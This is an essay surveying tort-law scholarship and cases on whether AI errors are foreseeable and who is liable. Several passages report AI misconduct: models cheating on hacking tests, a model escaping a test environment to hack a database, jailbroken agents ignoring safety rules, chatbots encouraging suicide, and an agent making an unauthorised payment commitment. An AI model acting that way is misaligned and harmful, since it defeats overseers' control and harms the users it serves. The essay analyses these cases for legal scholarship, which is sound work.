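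Companies sell AI largely to overcome the same limits. A hospital buys a diagnostic program because it finds patterns in patients' records that doctors miss. But a doctor who cannot see a pattern also cannot tell when it is misleading. If the program reports a rare disease she had not considered, she may have no idea whether to believe it, or she may wrongly feel sure that it is mistaken. If she could reliably judge such reports, the hospital would have had much less reason to buy the program. Selbst therefore considers it "almost tautological" that users will not foresee such errors.

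A court could still ask whether it was reasonable to use the program at all. If the program makes fewer mistakes than doctors, the answer may well be yes. The patient would then lose the case, because blaming the doctor for missing an error that no doctor could have detected would amount to strict liability.

Selbst gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to cut its misdiagnosis rate in cancer screenings from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients, it now misdiagnoses 50 instead of 100. Selbst expects these 50 to be almost entirely different people from the original 100, because machines and doctors make different mistakes. If so, doctors working alone would have diagnosed most of the 50 correctly.

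Some of the original 100 could have won malpractice claims by showing that a competent doctor would have caught what their own doctor missed. The 50 could not show this if their doctors had reasonably relied on the program. The hospital could predict roughly how many patients would be misdiagnosed, but not which ones. Selbst writes that errors stop being the operator's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology".

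He acknowledges that negligence law has always left some victims without compensation, because some accidents are nobody's fault. He thinks negligence law fails only if such cases become so common that people think the users of AI should be held responsible for them. His argument also depends on how little machine and human errors overlap, which researchers can measure.

### AI that people can check and AI that they cannot

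The argument applies much less to AI systems that copy human skills than to others. The vision system in a self-driving car, for example, is built to recognise dogs, buses and pedestrian crossings, and a person can look at the same scene and see whether it is right. If the car hits something, anyone watching knows it has made an error.

Other systems look for patterns that people cannot check. Selbst's clearest example is a security program that learns what normal traffic on a computer network looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs. If hackers were already inside the network during training, the program learns to treat their activity as normal. The staff have no independent description of normal traffic to compare with what the program learned.

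Medical advice can be equally hard to check. If a patient gets worse after a treatment that a program chose specifically for her, nobody can rerun her illness with a different treatment. A wrong diagnosis usually comes to light eventually, but often only because it has harmed the patient, which is too late to help the doctor decide whether to accept it.

Developers can sometimes make an uncheckable system checkable. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk had readable rules, so doctors could see that it was treating asthma as a good sign. Selbst thinks a doctor who saw this and still followed the model might be liable for malpractice. But doctors could recognise the error only because they already knew that asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, they would not have known whether the link was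 real or an error.

Readable rules therefore help mainly with errors that contradict what experts believe. Selbst expects most patterns to be less intuitive than the asthma one, since finding unintuitive patterns is the main reason to use machine learning.

People may also fail to stop errors they can easily recognise. Some partly automated cars return control to the driver when they reach a situation they cannot handle, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over. A court could require such vigilance, which would make drivers liable for lapses most people could not avoid. Or it could excuse drivers because an average person would do no better, which would leave victims without compensation. Grady calls liability for inevitable human lapses a "pocket of strict liability". It was tolerable as an exception, but Selbst worries that it could become the rule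 with these cars.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, whom Selbst cites, calls the people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver with criminal negligence.

### Whether experience will solve the problem

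Negligence law has adapted to many new technologies. People learn how a machine tends to fail, industries develop good practices, and courts begin to expect those practices. Selbst accepts that this could happen with AI. He cites a study of a sepsis-detection program in the Duke hospital system, where staff developed new intuitions about the program after using it for some time.

Some AI errors are already familiar. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented legal citations are better seen as a "foreseeable engineering risk" than as an unforeseeable accident, and that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents. This is compatible with Selbst's argument, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists, while a doctor cannot simply look up whether an unusual treatment is right for a particular patient.

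Selbst doubts that experience will be enough without help from legislators, partly because AI companies treat their data and test results as trade secrets. An expert witness from one company may therefore know little about another company's model. He also points out that many systems learn from local data, so one hospital's program may fail differently from another's. This objection is weaker now that many organisations use the same few general-purpose models. A flaw in a shared model can spread widely, but it is also easier to recognise. The speed of development is a more lasting difficulty, because a developer may replace a model several times before a court rules on it.

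He suggests requiring companies to disclose failures, collecting them in a public repository, and paying outsiders to find more. For medicine, he describes a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price to match checking to the risk. A doctor could order an extra test on a program's advice without special validation of the program, but would need validation before relying on it to prescribe a powerful drug. A program's advice could never justify giving a pregnant woman thalidomide, which causes birth defects.

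Selbst argues that suing the manufacturer might not work either, because no AI system is perfectly accurate and an error does not prove a defect. Suppose a well-designed program would misdiagnose 4 per cent of patients, but the hospital's program misdiagnoses 5 per cent. Even if a court calls the hospital's program defective, about four-fifths of its errors might have happened with the better one too. A patient may be unable to prove that the better program would have diagnosed her correctly. Selbst concludes that society will probably need a way to compensate victims that does not depend on fault.

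### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane, a researcher at Princeton University, agrees that AI errors are strange but places more responsibility on developers. AI systems lack the shared biology and experience that help people predict one another, but people tend to read human thoughts into them anyway. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Modern language models are far more convincing, partly because developers train them on human ratings of their answers. Raters reject obvious falsehoods, but they may reward false answers that sound credible.

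Asking a model why it did something does not help much. Rane cites research showing that a model's account of its reasoning can be plausible without reflecting what produced the answer. She also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and stocked it with inedible tungsten cubes. A person would be unlikely to do this, and Rane thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to predict it.

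Developers are better able than ordinary people to foresee harm. They cannot predict every odd output, but they know that some will occur, and they have the data, computers and access to look for them. However, they compete to release products quickly and gain little by publishing what could go wrong. Rane's paradox is that ordinary people cannot foresee the harm, while developers, who could with enough effort, have the least incentive to try.

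Negligence law can further discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a company that finds one and releases the product anyway will struggle to call the harm unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan (2026) similarly argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort liability is in some respects "actively perverse", because society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own systems. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since courts also ask what a reasonable developer would have discovered. But if the company never ran the tests, it is difficult for a claimant to prove what they would have revealed.

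Developers largely choose what to test and disclose, but Rane overstates the secrecy when she writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. Her own vending machine example comes from research that Anthropic published.

### Presumptions against the developer

Her solution is a set of presumptions, which are assumptions that a court or regulator makes until someone produces evidence against them. Two are for regulators. The first is that people will mistakenly attribute human-like understanding to AI systems, so developers would have to test how people respond. The second is that developers need legal incentives to look for dangers and share what they find.

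The other two are for courts. A court would presume that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict, unless the company that built or used the system showed otherwise. It would also presume that nobody should use AI for decisions that carry a significant risk of harming people.

A company could rebut these presumptions with a published analysis of its system's behaviour, including its failures. Rane also wants independent testers to try the system on a representative sample of its real uses, and other researchers to be able to verify the data and code. A new use would require a new review. Her example is a program designed to help with bail decisions but later sold for use in sentencing.

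Rane applies the presumptions to cases like the Uber crash, in which the car did not recognise that the pedestrian was jaywalking. Under ordinary rules, the victim's family would have to discover what went wrong from data that the company controlled. Under Rane's rules, the company would have to show how it had tested the car around pedestrians, including jaywalkers. It could not escape liability just by saying that nobody had predicted this failure, because the court would presume that AI behaves unpredictably.

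This helps with the problem of missing information, but it doesn't fully answer Selbst. A developer could test thoroughly, publish everything and still injure someone in a way no test revealed. If its openness protects it from liability, that victim is no better off than the patient with the undetectable misdiagnosis. The presumption against dangerous uses is also very broad, because any car carries a significant possibility of harm, even one that crashes much less often than human drivers.

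### Tying liability to the cause of the failure

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the mismatch between AI errors and tort law a "foreseeability gap". It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure. Developers would have to prioritize the provenance of their workflows, which means roughly where a system's data and other ingredients came from and what was done with them. The aim is to compensate victims while being fair to developers and users.

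The pneumonia model shows how such a rule might work. Suppose a hospital used the model to decide which patients to send home, and some of those with asthma died. If records showed that the developer had trained the model on patients who received intensive care and had ignored the effect of that care, that would be a good reason to hold the developer liable. If the developer had explained the problem and the hospital had used the model anyway, the hospital would be the more obvious defendant. It would not matter in either case whether anyone had predicted the particular error.

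A rule that depends on the cause of a failure would work best when the cause is easy to trace. Provenance records can show what went into a model, but they may not explain why it produced a certain output. Rane thinks that even the creators of a self-driving car probably could not say exactly what made it hit a pedestrian. The rule therefore needs a way to decide cases in which nobody can find the cause.

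### The car in the garage and move 37

All these errors have strange causes, but most of the resulting harms are ordinary, such as a missed diagnosis or a collision. In 2018, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, imagined a case in which the harm itself would be surprising.

The designers of a hybrid car tell its software to save fuel and allow it to experiment. The software finds that the car runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug the car in, so the software runs the petrol engine in the closed garage to charge the battery. Carbon monoxide kills everyone in the house. The designers knew the car might crash or run out of fuel, but it never occurred to them that it might poison anybody.

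Calo calls such cases "genuinely unforeseeable categories of harm" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). He also said, in remarks carried by Stanford CIS, that there is no perpetrator "because nobody intended this behavior". But negligence does not require intention, so the difficult question is whether the designers should have anticipated the danger from exhaust fumes. The answer might depend on whether a court described the harm narrowly, as poisoning by a car that started its own engine, or broadly, as death from exhaust fumes.

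Calo did not think that such cases would defeat the law. In a column whose opening appears in the blog post *Law Professor Looks at Driverless Cars* (2018), he predicts that American common law will adapt to driverless cars "just fine". Selbst did not find the garage case realistic. He also notes that anyone who describes a danger in advance has foreseen it, which is a problem for any example of an unforeseeable danger. Now that Calo has described the garage case, a carmaker would struggle to argue that nobody had thought of it.

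Selbst explains his own position with an example from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that one expert thought it must be a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. The move was strange, but it was still a move in Go. AlphaGo would have been unpredictable in an entirely different sense if it had responded to a losing position by flipping the board or phoning in a bomb threat.

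Selbst expected single-purpose tools to surprise people only within their assigned task, as AlphaGo did with move 37. A diagnostic program may fail for reasons that no doctor understands, but the result will be a wrong diagnosis or treatment, and the victim will be a patient. He conceded that courts would probably call this harm foreseeable under existing doctrine.

This concession makes his claim narrower than it first appears. The hospital can foresee that the program will harm some patients, but the doctor cannot tell which of its recommendations to reject, so the difficulty is in proving breach. Selbst still calls the errors functionally unforeseeable because he thinks the alternative is strict liability for every AI error, which courts are unlikely to accept. That may be right for the doctor, but it does not settle a claim against the developer, who might have tested the program more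 thoroughly or warned doctors about its weak points.

### What remains now that agents are in use

In 2020, Selbst wrote that every AI product on the market had a specified and limited purpose. He thought more general AI was many years away and essentially unrelated to existing machine learning. Companies now use machine-learned language models as general-purpose agents that carry out multi-step tasks and can use tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts. The same model may write software for one company and order inventory for another.

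Selbst's reassurance also relied on a person who would notice absurd advice and ignore it, but an agent often acts before anyone has looked. Agents also sometimes break the rules of a task. When models cheated on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, their behavior was closer to that than to an unusual choice within the rules.

His concession still holds for many narrow jobs. The tungsten cubes were a bizarre choice of stock, but a shop that buys things it cannot sell loses money, as it would under a bad human manager. If an agent can only order goods and set prices, the possible harms are fairly easy to list. This becomes much harder if the agent can also write to customers, install software and hire contractors. What a deployer can foresee therefore depends partly on how much access it gives the agent, which the deployer can control.

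Selbst also anticipated that courts might treat almost any harm as foreseeable if people know that a system could do almost anything. This would make foreseeability easier for victims to prove, but they would still have to prove that someone failed to take a reasonable precaution. A developer may have no good estimate of the probability in the Hand formula for most of the things an agent could do.

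Deciding whom to blame is also harder. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls what the AI produces or the developer can foresee its uses and harms. If someone asks ChatGPT to draft a contract and the draft contains errors, courts will probably hold the user responsible. AI agents weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight.

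*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that courts could call AI failures foreseeable in general, which would help establish a duty of care, but argues that courts would still have to divide the fault among several parties. Suppose a shop's AI agent buys dangerous toys after a customer persuades it to ignore its safety rules. The shop can blame the developer for weak safeguards, the developer can blame the shop for giving the agent too much freedom, and both can blame the customer.

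*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. It would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and escape liability when someone broke them. It is also wary of developers who confidently predict their agents' benefits but say the harms are impossible to predict.

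## The view that existing law can handle strange errors

Other scholars expect negligence law to cope with strange AI errors, because courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, and seldom whether anyone could have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. Anyone can foresee that a self-driving car that misreads road signs may hit someone, even though they can't predict which sign it will misread.

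### The kind of harm and the path to it

The best-known American illustration is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a 19-year-old employee was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of a machine with petrol in its fur, caught fire under the heater and ran back to the machine, causing an explosion that killed him. The Supreme Court of Mississippi held his employer liable. The employer should have known that petrol vapour near an open flame may explode, and it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen a rat carrying the flame to the vapour.

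Courts are less willing to impose liability when the harm itself is of an unexpected kind. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for Australia, ruled in 1961 that the operators were not liable for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of damage.

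The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and presented different evidence. This time the judge found that a ship's engineer would have seen a slight risk of fire. Since stopping the leak would have cost nothing, the Privy Council held the operators liable in 1966. The two cases differed on whether the fire was foreseeable because the parties had proved different things about what an engineer would have known.

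In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside to explore. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. The explosion was very unlikely, but the House of Lords decided that he could recover damages because anyone could foresee that a child who played with a paraffin lamp might burn himself.

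A year later, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Co*. A worker had knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals at about 800°C. A minute or so later, the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The heat had caused a chemical change in the cover that nobody at the time knew was possible. The man's lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable, and that an eruption was just another way for the liquid to burn someone. The judges disagreed and treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

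Lawyers have long struggled to reconcile these two cases, since both victims were burned by something everyone knew was hot. The results depend on how generally a court describes a harm when it asks whether the harm was foreseeable. If the judges in *Doughty* had described the harm as burns from molten liquid, the injured man would probably have won.

### The stove at three levels of description

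Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that controls the devices in someone's home. While the resident is asleep, it turns on the electric stove, which sets fire to something nearby, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose that the agent had misread a calendar entry about an early breakfast, and that the object was a tea towel. A court could describe the harm in at least three ways:

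- An agent misread a calendar entry and turned on a stove at 3 a.m. next to a tea towel. No developer would have predicted this, so the resident loses.
- Software that controlled a stove turned it on while nobody was watching and started a fire. Most people who thought about connecting a stove to software would think of this danger, so the harm was probably foreseeable.
- An autonomous agent malfunctioned and injured somebody. Every developer knows that this can happen, so the harm was certainly foreseeable, as almost any other injury would have been.

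The second description is the most useful because it suggests a precaution. The developer could have required somebody to press a button on the stove before the agent could heat it. Suppose this would cost $4 per home and remove a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fire that does $400,000 of damage. The expected loss is $8, so leaving out the button is negligent under the Hand formula. The developer does not need to know why an agent might turn on a stove, because the button works whatever the reason. Similarly, the employer in the rat case could have prevented the explosion by turning off the heater, and a rule against running an engine indoors would have prevented the deaths in Calo's garage.

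This approach works less well when no simple precaution guards against all the ways the harm could happen. For example, a hospital cannot add a button to a diagnostic program that stops only its wrong diagnoses.

### Foreseeing errors in general

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that much of the worry about AI and negligence comes from technological exceptionalism, the assumption that a new technology needs new law. A developer knows its system will sometimes be wrong. If the system has a specific job, the resulting harms are also easy to name, such as a missed illness or a collision.

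A developer can act on this general knowledge. Suppose a program examines 1,000 scans, of which 20 show tumours. At one setting it misses four tumours and raises 30 false alarms. At a more sensitive setting it misses one but raises 200 false alarms. The developer cannot predict which tumours the program will miss, but it can foresee both kinds of error and choose a reasonable balance. A missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up, though doctors may stop using a program that raises too many alarms. At some point, further training will also cost more than the errors it prevents would have cost.

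Herbosch asks whether it was reasonable for the deployer to rely on this system for this task. Deployers should choose a suitable system, supervise it where practical, and prefer one that can explain its answers. He would expect somewhat less of people who monitor routine automated tasks, since nobody can stay alert for hours. He also thinks a professional might sometimes be negligent for not using AI that clearly outperforms people.

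But Selbst had already conceded that the harms of single-purpose tools are foreseeable. His harder case was a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a program and could not have recognised its mistake. That patient would also lose under Herbosch's test. Herbosch compares such cases to ordinary medicine, where the law does not require careful doctors to save every patient. He therefore sees less reason than Selbst to change the law.

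He also makes an exception for future AI with general intelligence, whose behaviour might be so unexpected that no one could predict even the kind of harm it would cause. He suggests the difficulty could grow as agents become more autonomous. This exception matters more now that companies use general-purpose agents for many different jobs.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, deals with general-purpose systems more directly. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. She thinks misuse and malfunctions fit existing doctrines fairly easily. Alignment failures are harder, because experts warn about them in general but can rarely predict a specific one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* leaves how broadly to describe a risk to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. Lior wants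 them to describe it broadly, because companies know about the problem and sell the technology anyway, and a narrow description would let those companies use the problem as a defence.

One of her examples is a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the earth's resources making them. She takes it as evidence that people can foresee even catastrophic harm from AI. But if a thought experiment about paperclips makes a harm foreseeable, hardly any harm from AI could be unforeseeable.

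### Opacity as a design choice

Abungu wants to change only one part of negligence law. American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause (whether the breach was closely enough related to the harm). Juries usually decide breach and proximate cause, but judges decide duty, so a judge who finds no duty can end a case before it reaches a jury.

States differ on how much a claimant must show to establish a duty of care. Arizona and Wisconsin courts no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a court that looks closely at the facts, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted how its planning software would interact with this hospital's data.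 The judge might then dismiss the case.

He proposes that judges recognise a broad category instead. Developers of autonomous agents would owe a duty of care covering any personal injury resulting from the agents' misuse, misalignment or malfunction, but not purely financial losses. The patient's family would still have to convince a jury that the developer had been careless and that the death was closely enough related to its carelessness.

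Abungu argues mainly that developers choose to make their systems opaque. Engineers often define a machine by its inputs and outputs. A coffee machine, for example, turns water and beans into coffee, and its designer doesn't have to consider where the beans come from. Abungu argues that developers who use neural networks similarly define the task by its inputs and outputs and leave the network to work out the rest. They could use simpler models with rules that people can read, but they usually prefer neural networks because the networks are more accurate. Developers also choose to let agents act without asking for approval. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability that they engineered.

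He cites cases in which American courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had made the truth hard to establish. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

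Abungu anticipates the objection that the whole industry uses neural networks, and replies that courts have sometimes found an entire industry's customs careless. Some point out that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to understand, but he answers that the companies are trying to repair the results of their earlier choices.

The argument is strongest for choices about what an agent may do, because the developer was free not to give its agent control of a stove. It is weaker for opacity, because no system built from readable rules can yet hold a conversation or write software as well as a large neural network. A developer that refused to build anything opaque would have to give up most of its products. Abungu himself writes that the risks are inseparable from the benefits, which sounds more like Harper's argument for strict liability.

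### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence because it is general. Foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots and agents, can do many jobs and cause harm in many ways, while other legal rules apply to particular situations. Product liability, for instance, usually requires somebody to have sold or distributed a product, but a model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database. A victim of such an incident could sue for negligence even though nobody had sold the model.

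He also argues that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful services. Suppose a model's medical advice is worth $100 million a year to society, of which the developer earns $10 million, and causes $20 million a year in harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the service, although society would be $80 million better off with it. Under negligence, a careful developer would not have to pay for that harm and could keep offering the service.

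Supporters of strict liability answer that the government could subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would help, because a general subsidy would not change how a developer decides what its model may say. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine would still have a reason to make its model refuse questions about them. Only a subsidy for answering such questions would offset that reason, and a government is unlikely to design one for every useful answer.

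His next argument concerns disasters that could bankrupt a developer. Suppose a company with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the company everything it has, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because it might then avoid paying at all.

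This argument assumes that juries can recognise reasonable care in advanced AI development. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts will make mistakes and that even negligence liability may discourage some useful services. He expects judges to limit these problems by dismissing weak claims early, on the ground that the defendant owed no duty or could not have breached it. Abungu worries that judges may also use this power to dismiss good claims.

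Negligence law also has a gap, because it generally covers physical injury and property damage but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. If a careless developer released an AI sales agent that defrauded a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if people did them. In support, he cites a 2023 New York case in which a bank could be liable for negligent supervision of an employee who committed fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that he might.

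### A rule for obvious malfunctions

The other difficulty is proving carelessness. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide. His parents could probably find evidence that the developer had been careless, but only after an expensive search through technical documents. They might also struggle to find an expert witness, since many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on those companies for access to models.

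Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence. If a claimant proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still present evidence of its precautions. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. American product liability law already has a similar doctrine, and European product liability law has a comparable rule for obvious malfunctions.

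He suggests two main tests for a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people. Courts could use either or both. He also mentions a possible third test, which compares a model's behaviour with what its developer intended.

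A chatbot that encourages suicide would satisfy both tests. The home agent would satisfy only the second. A person who turns on a stove by mistake commits no crime, but people clearly expect their stoves to stay off while they sleep. The first test covers behaviour that resembles human wrongdoing, so victims of failures that look less human would depend mostly on the second. Neither test would help a patient who received a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan accepts this, because he does not want developers to pay for every reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

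The doctrine resembles res ipsa loquitur, which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, and it too depends on a generalisation that such accidents usually result from carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that a developer either failed to test properly or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. The strength of that inference depends on how much care reduces the rate of malfunctions. Suppose that half of all conversations are with carelessly developed models, which malfunction in a certain way 30 times per million conversations, and half are with carefully developed models, which do so 10 times per million. Three-quarters of these malfunctions then come from careless developers. If care reduces the rate only from 30 to 25, the share falls to about 55 per cent. Jurors know from ordinary life that barrels seldom fall out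 of windows unless somebody has been careless, but they have no such experience of language models.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

Foreseeability posed little difficulty in the first decisions about chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket at the normal price. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. The airline refused to pay the difference and, as Lior recounts, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

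The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot made the mistake, and the airline had not explained how the chatbot worked. Any company could foresee that customers might lose money if it quoted them the wrong price. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning resembles a malfunction doctrine because the tribunal inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer.

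The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* on several grounds: the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had quickly established that the story was false, and Walters had suffered no damage.

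The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, since it had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing it could produce false statements. The judge replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that holding otherwise would amount to strict liability. OpenAI had foreseen hallucinations in general, but that did not prove it had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

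Two days later, a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming dependent on a chatbot that imitated fictional characters. Florida law recognises a duty of care when an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm, and the judge held that Garcia's allegations were sufficient. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design. At this early stage she had to assume the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. Ramakrishnan reports that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury will decide those questions.

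In later complaints, the families of other users have tried to connect harmful chatbot conversations to familiar human faults. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model one day before a competing Google product. A jury can easily understand a company rushing a product to market, even though the model's behaviour may be hard to explain. If claimants can prove such allegations, they will not need a new theory of AI error, but they will still have to show that more testing would probably have prevented the harm.

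### When a description covers everything

*Walters* shows the limit of describing harm very generally. If "the system may make mistakes" is a specific enough description, every AI error is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing. The claimant must still prove a breach, so this creates strict liability only if a jury also treats the decision to release an imperfect system as the breach. Developers would then have to pay for every harmful error, however careful they had been.

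Courts can reduce this danger by identifying the careless act first. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In the rat case, the careless act was using petrol near a flame, so the relevant harm was a fire or explosion. In the stove case, it was letting an agent heat a stove without anyone's approval, so the relevant harm was a fire. Including the calendar entry would make the description of the harm too specific, because requiring approval would have prevented the fire with or without that entry. "Injury by an AI agent" is too general because it does not identify anything the developer should have done differently.

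This method cannot help a claimant who cannot identify a careless act, such as the patient with the undetectable misdiagnosis or anyone injured by a failure that thorough testing would have missed. After an accident, jurors may also judge a defendant too harshly for omitting a precaution. A button on the stove seems obvious once there has been a fire, but the same agent may control dozens of devices, each of which could fail in several ways.

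### Dividing the fault

Even if a court decides that somebody was careless, several parties may share the blame. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing its autonomy as a complete defence. The law rules out arguments like Air Canada's, but as *Acting with AI* points out, it does not determine each party's share of the blame.

*Acting with AI* describes an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but apparently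 not to spend that much. The developer could have required the agent to ask before making large commitments, and Heyneman could have given it narrower instructions.

The paper proposes that courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. This would determine which existing rules apply. If a person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and the ordinary rules about defects and warnings apply. If a person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, the relationship resembles hiring an independent contractor, and courts would ask who controlled the method. If a person follows the AI's advice, as lawyers did when they filed briefs with invented cases, the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation fit more closely.

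Sometimes the agent changes its own intermediate goals without checking with anyone. The paper compares this to an employee who goes off on private business during working hours, for which employers are often not liable. It also supports applying strict product liability. Lior rejects the comparison because an AI agent has no private business and exists only to do its assigned tasks. She would hold liable whoever was best able to influence the agent, which is often the developer at first and the operator once such agents are in wide use. If several parties controlled it together, each would be liable for the whole loss.

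The record should help in Heyneman's case by showing whether the agent ever asked him about the sponsorship. But it may not explain why the agent agreed to pay, and it does not show whether the developer had tested for such behaviour. The relevant mistake may also have occurred much earlier. Ramakrishnan mentions careless testing firms and suppliers of bad training data, though he thinks courts should perhaps hold them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. If a university carelessly retrained a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, he would hold the university liable, but would hold the developer liable only if it had reason to expect such carelessness.

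The division of fault can determine how much a victim receives. Suppose a jury assesses a loss at $100,000 and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the deployer and 20 per cent to a user who jailbroke the agent. Some American states would let the victim collect the full amount from the developer, which could then try to recover $50,000 from the other two. In other states, each party owes only its own share. If the deployer is bankrupt and nobody can find the user, a victim in one of those states receives $50,000, even though everyone agrees the harm was foreseeable.

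## The view that machines should be judged by their accident rates

Some scholars think the law should focus less on why a machine failed than on how often machines like it fail. If driverless cars injure half as many people per mile as human drivers do, the public is better off with them, even if no human driver would have caused some of the remaining crashes. This approach uses a human benchmark, which compares a machine's rate of harm with that of people doing the same task. A court or regulator needs only a count of injuries and a measure of activity, such as miles driven or scans read, and doesn't have to explain a neural network or predict its next mistake.

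### Abbott's reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that tort law discourages automation even where it would make people safer. A human driver who injures someone pays only if she was negligent. If software was driving, the victim can sue the supplier under product liability, which Abbott treats as strict, meaning that the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Suppose human drivers in a town cause 100 crashes a year, 70 of them negligently, and machines would cause 80. At $50,000 a crash, the human drivers would pay $3.5 million and the machines' supplier would pay $4 million, even though the machines would prevent 20 crashes.

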